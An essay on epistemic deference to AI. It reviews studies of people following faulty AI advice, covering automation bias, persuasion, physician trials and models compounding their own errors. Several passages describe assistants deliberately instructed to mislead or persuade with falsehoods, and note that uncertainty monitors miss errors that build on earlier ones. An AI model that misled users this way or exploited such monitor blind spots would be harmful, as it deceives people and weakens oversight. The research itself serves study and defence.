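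The difference matters when the operator can suspend judgment. Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), accepts preemption but rejects Zagzebski's justification for it. By her account, he argues that Raz's cases offer two options, such as selling a stock or keeping it, whereas a believer can also withhold belief and so avoid the worst outcome. She replies that the authority can withhold belief too, and that one should then do the same. The vibration system, however, can only answer yes or no. Suppose that a false belief about a bearing would do the operator five times as much harm as a true one would do good. At 90 percent confidence she should believe the verdict, because 0.9 is more than 5 × 0.1. At 79 percent she should withhold belief, because 0.79 is less than 5 × 0.21, and have someone open the pump, an inspection that the preemptionist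 operator would skip.

### When the operator has information the system lacks

Now suppose that a maintenance crew bolted scaffolding to the pump's frame yesterday. The operator saw them do it, and she knows that scaffolding makes a healthy pump shake. The sensors register only the shaking. Suppose that when she has information of this kind she is right 95 percent of the time, while the system is still right 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 such cases the system alone would be right in 45 and the operator alone in 95:

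$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32$$

The real figure is probably lower, because scaffolding is just the sort of thing that would mislead a vibration sensor.

| | Operator right 70% of the time | Operator right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **System right when they disagree** | 79% | 32% |
| **Preemption** | Believe the system, with 90% confidence | Believe the system, unless she first judges that it is no authority on this pump |
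| **Total evidence** | Believe the system, with 79% confidence | Keep her own verdict, with 68% confidence |

Only the "unless" keeps preemption from giving bad advice here. Under Zagzebski's condition, the operator should defer only if deferring is more likely to get her the truth, and on this pump it isn't. Jäger describes a similar defense by Constantin and Grundmann. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and doesn't see it. Constantin and Grundmann say that the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain, because the layperson now has a method at least as good as the astronomer's. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would also lose her authority over the question if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. Accepting this defense also means conceding most of what Lackey wants, because the operator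 has to compare the system's evidence with her own to find out whether the system is still an authority on this pump.

People often can't tell whether an authority has already taken their reasons into account. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough, and flew off without explaining. Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his calculation. It can be easier to tell with a narrow system, because the operator can look up which sensors feed it and see, for example, that none of them detects scaffolding. It is harder with a language model that draws on a vast amount of training text and a long context.

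The operator can also be wrong about having special information. Suppose she overrules the system whenever she thinks she has some, but really has it in only a share *q* of those cases. In the others she is right 70 percent of the time, as usual. Overruling the system pays only if

$$0.95q + 0.70(1-q) > 0.90$$

which requires *q* to be above 0.8. A mistaken override costs her four times as much accuracy as a good one gains, so an operator who finds something special about every third pump would do better to defer every time. To my mind this is the best argument left to the preemptionist. It supports strict deference as a rule for people who are bad at recognizing exceptions, and it doesn't show that their other evidence has lost its force.

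### Artificial epistemic authorities

Benjamin Lange argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems could be artificial epistemic authorities, if authority depends on reliability and a superior position rather than on having beliefs or intending to communicate. Such systems already give advice in fields like diagnosis and financial risk, outperform people in some narrow tasks, and find patterns in data that no person could. Users often can't follow how they work, but laypeople often can't follow a specialist's reasoning either. Jäger, whose definition of an authority requires a substantially better position, remarks that someone who is right 80 percent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time.

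Lange draws here on Hauswald's functional view. Mizrahi (2025) reports in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that Hauswald considers the arguments for and against calling language models authorities and proposes revising the standard concept so that it can fit them. Mizrahi objects that nothing can be an authority if it can't take responsibility or answer for what it says. Koskinen (2023) describes a related and widely accepted view of science in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. On this view, researchers who depend on work they can't inspect need to trust one another, and they can trust only agents whom others can hold accountable. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini deny in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can have genuine expertise. According to *New Publication*, an announcement by the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical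 ethics (IBME), their position allows AI only a weak authority in certain contexts.

Accountability matters a great deal when a bearing fails and someone has to answer for it, but it doesn't change the 79 percent.

Lange defines AI Preemptionism as the view that when a recognized artificial authority outputs that *p* in its domain, the user should treat the output as a preemptive reason to believe *p*, one that replaces any independent reasons she had for or against *p*. He thinks the view is especially tempting for AI because a narrow system doesn't tire and its results are easier to reproduce than a doctor's. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is an AI.

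The first is uncritical deference. An authority may have missed something that a layperson knows. Lange expects users to assume that an opaque system with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account, and so to discard those reasons more readily than they would with a human expert. This prediction about behavior needs experimental support.

Lange also worries about entrenchment. Lackey had objected that a member of a white supremacist group could conscientiously judge its leaders to be authorities, because the group's beliefs shape her judgment. Lange adds that algorithms can select what people see without their noticing, and that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might alert a user to a failure. The claim about hesitation seems overstated for chat assistants, which often produce hesitant phrases, though these help only if they are more common when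 the assistant is wrong.

The last objection is that users lose the basis of their own beliefs. A doctor who sets aside her clinical reasons and accepts an unexplained diagnosis has no means of reconstructing or questioning it. A human specialist could at least discuss the case with her in terms they both understand.

In place of preemption, Lange proposes that the output should be a contributory reason, which the user combines with her own. He turns this into a rule. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

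1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The scaffolding falls under the fourth condition, so the rule gives the operator sensible advice in both cases, but it fits less well with the definition it is meant to spell out. On an ordinary pump none of the conditions applies, and she simply defers. That looks like preemption with a list of exceptions, whereas a contributory reason would leave her 79 percent confident and might lead her to get a wrench. The fourth condition also doesn't specify how good her reasons have to be. An operator who can always think of something the system overlooked would meet it every day and do worse than one who never overruled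 the system.

Lange concludes that few current systems would qualify as authorities. At a minimum, a system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing checks of its reliability, and a way for users to tell when one of the exceptions applies. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close, where they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can second-guess odd results.

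### How a layperson could identify one

People who need an authority are usually badly placed to judge who is one. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) adds that an expert is an authority on a particular question only if their belief about it is well founded. The vibration system's record is evidence about bearings in general, so the operator still needs some reason to think this bearing is a normal case.

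According to Jäger, Thomas Grundmann thinks any layperson can check whether other authorities disagree with a claim, whether it contains a logical mistake, and whether it has consequences that another discipline shows to be false. These checks work better for catching an outrageous claim than for choosing between two plausible systems.

Lackey suggests that people can recognize a good advisor even when they can't tell who is more reliable, because they can judge who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. This is reasonable advice for her example, hospital ethics consultants, but poor advice for chat assistants, because developers train them to give clear, patient and agreeable answers on every subject. The qualities she lists would therefore hardly help a person tell the subjects on which an assistant is reliable from those on which it is not. Lackey also requires an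 expert to be reliable, and the decision to defer to an AI has to depend mostly on that requirement.

The surest way to tell whether the system is more reliable is to compare verdicts with outcomes that don't depend on it. When the crew opens a pump, they can see whether the bearing has worn. The operator could take 50 past cases in which she and the system each gave a verdict before the crew looked. Only the cases where they disagreed can show which of them is more reliable. On the figures above, there would be about 17 of these, and the system would be right in 13 or 14. If the two were equally reliable, the system would be right in 13 or more of the 17 only about once in 40 tries. The operator can make this comparison without knowing anything about how the system works.

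Many people can't run such a test. A patient has one diagnosis, no record of her own judgments and perhaps no clear outcome for years. She has to rely on a hospital or regulator to have run the test, so her deference to the system depends on her deference to them.

### What deference does to the skill of noticing failures

Lackey warns that someone who listens only to an authority stops looking for other evidence and making her own connections, so she has very little to go on if she eventually has to reject the authority. Lange calls the professional version "expertise atrophy", in which a specialist who always defers may lose the ability to catch the system's mistakes. He argues that his account reduces this danger because users have to stay alert for exceptions, but he doesn't measure either effect. If exceptions are rare, deferring by default could also leave an operator with little practice.

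The lost skill would be hard to notice. If the operator's own accuracy slipped from 70 to 60 percent, the share of disagreements in which the system is right would rise from 79 to 86 percent. The case for deferring gets stronger as she gets worse, so the comparison would never give her a reason to stop deferring.

She also loses a way to detect faults in the system. Suppose a software update cuts the system's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent. An operator who is right 70 percent of the time would then disagree with it in 46 percent of cases instead of 34. Over 200 cases that is about 92 disagreements instead of 68, a larger increase than chance would normally produce. An operator whose skill has declined to guessing would disagree half the time before and after the update, and one who copies the system's verdict would never disagree. Neither would notice the fault until the pumps began to fail.

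Explanations might slow the decline. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority" who helps people see which of their own reasons were good and where they went wrong. Teachers usually want their pupils to learn this way rather than simply replace their reasons with the teacher's opinion. A system could help the operator in the same way by displaying the vibration pattern behind each verdict, provided that pattern actually produced the verdict.

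As a simpler precaution, she can write down her own verdict on some of the pumps before she looks at the system's. This keeps her in practice and lets her track how often she and the system disagree. A preemptionist can do this too, because she can record her own opinion and still believe the system.

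## How much do people act on AI outputs without checking them?

An operator who writes down her verdict before seeing the system's can later count how often she switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Researchers do something similar by deliberately giving people wrong advice and comparing their results with those of people who had better advice or none. Without that comparison, agreement with a wrong answer is weak evidence that the advice influenced someone, because they might have made the same mistake anyway.

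### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone. Another 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

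People working alone got 45.8 percent of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. They opened the chat on just over half of the problems, and when it then gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have reached the same wrong answers unaided. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, which was 14.3 percentage points across all the faulty trials. People opened the chat on 52.8 percent of these trials. If the whole drop came from the trials where they did, the bad advice led to about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 times people consulted the chatbot. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

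Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count a surrender on every trial where someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, so their count also includes people who thought the problem through and made the same mistake themselves.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they requested from the chatbot, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without pay or feedback. Their accuracy was still only 45.5 percent when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2 percent on the one problem they had to solve without it.

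### An assistant with a bad record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop following an assistant that is always wrong. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. For the first four, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95 percent. Some students could talk with the assistant, while others saw only a line naming one answer as correct. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

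| Assistant's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | One line, with feedback | One line, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answer after each question became much warier of the bad assistant. The feedback also made them more likely to be misled by the good assistant's one wrong answer, which led two thirds of them to give up a right answer they had been almost sure of. Feedback taught students how much to trust each assistant, but it didn't help them spot a false claim from an assistant they trusted.

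Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be chance. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one. But on a final question they were unsure about, they followed the two about equally often (89 and 90 percent). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats skepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes, since a person can doubt a source and still do what it recommends.

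These rates come from an assistant told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to state falsehoods. An assistant that is merely mistaken may be easier to resist.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Training in the critical use of AI doesn't stop people from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group's leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent in the group with unaltered recommendations. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29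 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

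*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate among pathologists judging whether tumor cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, a pathologist abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. But in some of the 560, no such switch was possible because the AI was right or the pathologist had started out wrong. To measure how often people yield to bad advice, we need to count only the cases in which the person started out right and the advice was wrong.

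### Rejecting advice that is right

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, and could revise each answer after seeing an AI system's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times (35 percent).

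The opposite error, failing to adopt correct advice, led to more wrong answers. In 171 decisions the physician was initially wrong and the system was right, and in 61 of these (36 percent) the physician did not adopt the right answer. The two errors occurred at almost the same rate, but physicians had more than three times as many opportunities to be corrected as to be misled. The study's counts imply that the system was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time. This doesn't justify always copying the system, because a count of right answers treats harmless and dangerous errors alike. But it does show that under-reliance, the rejection of advice better than one's own judgment, can be as much of a problem as gullibility.

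Shaw and Nave cite earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", in which people use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, and by Logg and colleagues on "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks.

Under-reliance may also explain some disappointing medical trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone did well. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. Some physicians may have rejected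 good advice, but others may never have received it because they gave the model too little information.

### Why people skip the check

Researchers first described automation bias, or excessive trust in automated recommendations, in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. An operator makes an error of commission if she opens a healthy pump because the vibration system reports a failing bearing, and an error of omission if she ignores a knocking noise because the system reports nothing.

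People act on AI outputs without checking them partly because their attention is limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to attend to. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure didn't yield to wrong advice more often, but their estimates were further off when they did.

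Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, argue that people treat the output of chat systems as a finished product instead of material to evaluate because it is fluent. A smooth paragraph can hide gaps that would be obvious in rough notes. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this effect plausible but found no direct test of it. Jones and colleagues come fairly close to one. In their study, conversations changed students' answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for single lines, but the conversations also contained arguments and let students ask questions.

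Checking also takes time, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. This can be reasonable. If each check takes six minutes, checking all the answers from the system that got 950 of 1,000 questions about pump ratings right would take 100 hours and find 50 errors. Checking only the 100 answers about rare pumps would take ten hours and find 32 of those errors. An operator who skips most checks may be using her time well, provided she knows which answers are more likely to be wrong. That is harder to tell when the answers about rare pumps are as well written as the others.

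### Persuasion and accuracy

A model in conversation can also produce claims faster than anyone can check them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them of a set position, and the researchers measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. A model told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. One told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

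The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. Training methods and prompts that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten under other prompts, so it may have run out of accurate ones. The result therefore doesn't mean that people find falsehoods more convincing than truths. It is still a problem for listeners, because a large number of factual claims looks like a sign of good evidence.

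However, people accept an AI's answer more often when it is right, at least on questions where they feel confident. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who felt confident of their own answer to the opening question, before the assistant had any track record, switched to the assistant's conflicting answer 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. On questions students were unsure about, this difference disappeared.

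*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage at full speed extended to behavior. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. These experiments measured influence but not errors, because opinions and donations can't be marked right or wrong.

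### Remedies

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of AI outputs can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, someone diagnosing a pump can check a rating quoted from a data sheet in a minute, but checking a paragraph about bearing physics may take longer than listening to the pump.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, citations both helped and hindered physicians, although they should make checking easier. The physicians had to judge whether each source supported the system's answer.

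| | Adopted the system's right answer | Kept their own right answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one source seemed supportive** | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| **No source seemed supportive** | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to give weight to the sources, because the system was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most raters found support and on 65.8 percent of the others. The danger is that physicians will accept the few wrong answers that appear to have support. The 23 cases are a small sample, and the study did not assign supportive sources at random, so physicians who already believed an answer may have been more likely to see support for it. The study also required them to assess the sources, which people using a chatbot at work may never open.

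Some randomized evidence supports showing people how confident to be in an AI's output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, and the traffic light can help only with errors that the other models detect.

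Making people answer before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But it is not enough on its own, because the dermatologists and the students all committed to an answer first, and many still abandoned a correct one.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers gave people AI-written questions to guide their research into whether a model's answers were true. The questions did not improve people's judgments overall, and in the first wave of the study, people who received them did worse than those who didn't.

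### The Althea experiment

A system could also withhold its verdict and let users reach their own. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 961 participants and a fact-checking system of the same name. One group received a verdict with a summary of the evidence. A second explored the evidence with the system's guidance but got no verdict. A third received only instructions on how to check a claim and searched on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news.

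The two groups that used Althea made the largest immediate gains in accuracy, about one standard deviation over the news readers. Ten days later, everyone judged claims without the system. Some claims were repeats, and people might simply have remembered the corrections, so the new claims were the real test of skill. Neither Althea group did better than the news readers on the new claims, while the people who had searched for themselves kept a large advantage.

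Churina and colleagues conclude that the help that most improves people's accuracy in the moment is the least likely to teach them to check claims on their own. They randomly assigned people to the two Althea groups and the news group, so the finding that withholding the verdict left no lasting skill is fairly secure, at least for this design. Comparisons with the self-search group are weaker because it was added in a later phase, and its members may have differed from the others to begin with.

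Other experiments support the same conclusion. Kuhn and colleagues describe randomized trials by Liu and colleagues in which people performed better while they had AI help, but afterwards did worse on their own and gave up more often. Those who had mainly asked for solutions did worse than they had at the start, while those who had asked for hints improved. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used the tool, because the two groups had started at the same level. But people chose what to ask for, and those who wanted only hints may have been keener to learn.

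The immediate gain may be all that matters to an operator who needs one pump rating today. But a plant that relies on her to catch the system's mistakes has a reason to make her look up some ratings herself, even if she gets a few more of them wrong.

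## How do a system's earlier errors become premises for its later answers?

An unchecked answer also affects the system that produced it, because it stays in the context and influences what the model generates next. In the waterworks example, the guess of 8 bar reached the relief valve through a saved note, but within a single conversation a wrong figure can spread without any note.

### How a guess becomes a reason

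A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the text the model received and $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the answer. The model's own earlier tokens stand to the right of the bar together with the user's question, so they influence the next token whether they are right or wrong. Suppose the operator asks whether she can run a pump at 7 bar when its real limit is 6. An error can develop in four steps:

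1. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 55 percent and "No" 45 percent, and the software picks "Yes".
2. The text now contains "Yes", with no sign that it was a close call.
3. A reason usually follows such an answer, so the model continues with "the pump's limit is 8 bar".
4. The operator asks where to set the relief valve. The conversation already gives a limit of 8 bar, so the most likely answer is 8 bar.

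The figure entered the conversation to justify a guess, and the next answer uses it as evidence.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, named this pattern hallucination snowballing. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. 9677 is prime, but GPT-4 answered no and offered the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9685. Both models began with yes or no more than 95 percent of the time, before writing any reasoning. Testing whether a number is prime takes more computation steps than a model can do while producing one token, so the first word was often a guess. In a new session, they then showed each model the false claims it had made to support its answers. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

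The models' explanations therefore often contradicted information the models had. The rates may slightly overstate how often, because the correct reply to the check was "no" in each example the paper gives, and a model that tends to answer "no" would do well. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors, but in nearly all of those that remained, an early false step had led to another false claim.

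### New mistakes as well as inherited ones

In the pump conversation, the later answer repeats a figure from the earlier one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether past errors also make unrelated new errors more likely. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model added correctly to its own previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward did not count as a new error.

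If a model got each step right with a fixed probability $p$, it would complete $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. At 99 percent accuracy per step, that probability would drop below one half at step 69. But the models' accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' past answers in the history with answers that were wrong at a chosen rate. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did on that turn.

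Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their experiment is the clearest evidence for it because they varied the errors in the history while keeping the task and its length the same. They suggest that it has the same origin as a model's useful ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Training rewards the most likely continuation of a text, which may be another mistake if the text is already full of them.

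The running total is an artificial task, and evidence from realistic work is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that roughly 20 to 48 percent of the failures looked similar to those on the running-total task, but they had no control runs for comparison.

A model may repeat an error even when its context reports the failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on tasks in which a tool call had failed and the transcript included the error message. The models' most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call on 19 percent of items, compared with none before the failure was in the transcript. Most of this effect came from having the call in the transcript, and the error message did little to counteract it.

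Larger models also rely on wrong answers in their context. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted errors as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. They report that such errors cut the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38 percent in math and 40 percent in coding. The coding test used problems the model had already failed once, so the effect on easier problems may be smaller. In tests that repeated the mistake, going from one repetition to five lowered performance by at least another 14 percent.

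*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a model to classify 150 real chatbot conversations and found that past replies had too much influence in about 14 percent of turns. In one case, the user moved a story to a new location and the chatbot confused the new setting with the old one.

### Wrong references that return

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) looked for recurring errors in longer conversations about specialist subjects. The benchmark's 950 opening questions cover law, research, medicine and programming. A second model writes two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite sources for its claims except in programming. For the research questions, the study counted how many wrong references from the first answer reappeared in a later one.

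| Model | Wrong references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.48% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.50% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.42% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.34% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.91% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.70% |

Fan and colleagues read these counts as a sign of self-conditioning, but they did not repeat the follow-up questions with the first answer removed. The counts therefore measure how often wrong references recur, not how often the first answer caused the repetition. A model that has learned a garbled version of a paper's title may produce the same wrong reference twice, even if it never sees its first attempt. The follow-up questions may also give some models more chances than others to cite the same source.

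A low share does not mean a model is accurate, either. DeepSeek-Reasoner had the lowest share but the most wrong references, while GPT-5.2 had among the fewest. With thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the share was lower for GPT-5.2 and higher for GPT-5.

In the benchmark, unsupported claims became more common in later turns in law, research and medicine, but less common in programming. Fan and colleagues noticed the programming conversations tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function. The questions in the other subjects may have become harder, which would raise the error rate even if earlier errors did not cause later ones.

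### Do larger models snowball faster?

Sinha and colleagues found that larger models still self-condition. Chakrabarti (2026) claims in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that the effect gets stronger as models grow. In this study, open models wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. In the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim raised the risk that the next claim would also be unsupported. The risk rose by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one about 13 times larger. The second row below multiplies the first by these factors.

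| Chance that a claim is unsupported | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **After a supported claim** | 74% | 29% |
| **After an unsupported claim** | about 80% | about 50% |

The larger model makes fewer errors in both situations. The small model's factor also has a ceiling, because a risk of 74 percent can be multiplied by at most 1.35 before it reaches 100 percent. Odds have no such ceiling, and the factor calculated from odds still increases, from about 1.4 to about 2.4.

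The increase could also occur because a larger model's remaining mistakes cluster in the hard parts of an answer, even if none of them causes the next. In a biography, for example, the model may get a famous career right and make its remaining mistakes about an obscure childhood. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This makes it less likely that topics that are hard throughout explain the increase, but it doesn't address hard passages within an answer.

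To isolate the cause, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. The method compares the probabilities that the model and a stronger "oracle" model give to each possible token $x$:

$$\delta(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_O(x)$$

The average of $\delta$ over the model's own choices measures how much the two models differ overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is high when the models agree about most tokens but disagree sharply about some. Where the disagreement passed a threshold, the procedure adjusted the model's probabilities to reduce the variance without changing the average. This adjustment lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent across six models. Applying it only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors.

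So the second error was often avoidable. But the intervention left the first error in the text and used the stronger model's probabilities to decide which tokens to suppress, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge. Rewriting the history, as Sinha and colleagues did, tests the earlier error's effect more directly.

The trend from 1.08 to 1.71 covers one family of models, up to 8 billion parameters. Other parts of the study include models of up to 32 billion parameters and two more families, but all the models ran without thinking, and the study did not cover dialogue or reasoning tasks. On one benchmark, the error rate of the largest Qwen3 model rose from about 11 percent at the start of an answer to 28 percent at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63 to 72 percent. The title therefore needs a qualification, because the larger model deteriorated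 more but was still far more accurate at the end.

Later errors may also be harder to spot. A common warning signal is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30 percent lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. A monitor that flags only uncertain claims would tend to miss the errors that build on earlier ones.

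### From a checkable figure to an approved conclusion

When several agents work in sequence, one agent's error reaches the next in a different form. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied a pipeline of four agents that write financial reports. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a narrative, and the fourth reviews it. Each later agent sees only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output, changing most of them by 15 to 40 percent.

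They then looked for the errors at each stage in two ways. GPT-4o read the text without any source documents and flagged suspicious claims, while a simple program compared the numbers with reference values. The example in the table starts from a cost whose true value was $63.1 billion.

| Agent | Example of the error | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | Costs were $71.2 billion | 72.0% | 97.7% |
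| **Analyst** | Costs rose 8.3 percent | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| **Writer** | Supply problems pushed costs up | 53.2% | 76.3% |
| **Reviewer** | The analysis is sound | 50.9% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points between the first stage and the last. Neither check flagged 82 of the errors (23.7 percent) in the final report. Singh and Pawar count all 82 as surviving undetected, but the later agents may have left some of the figures out.

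GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones can do better. Qwen3.5 caught 87.0 percent of the errors at the first stage. The researchers did not test it on the later stages, but projected that its rate would fall to 60 to 65 percent there.

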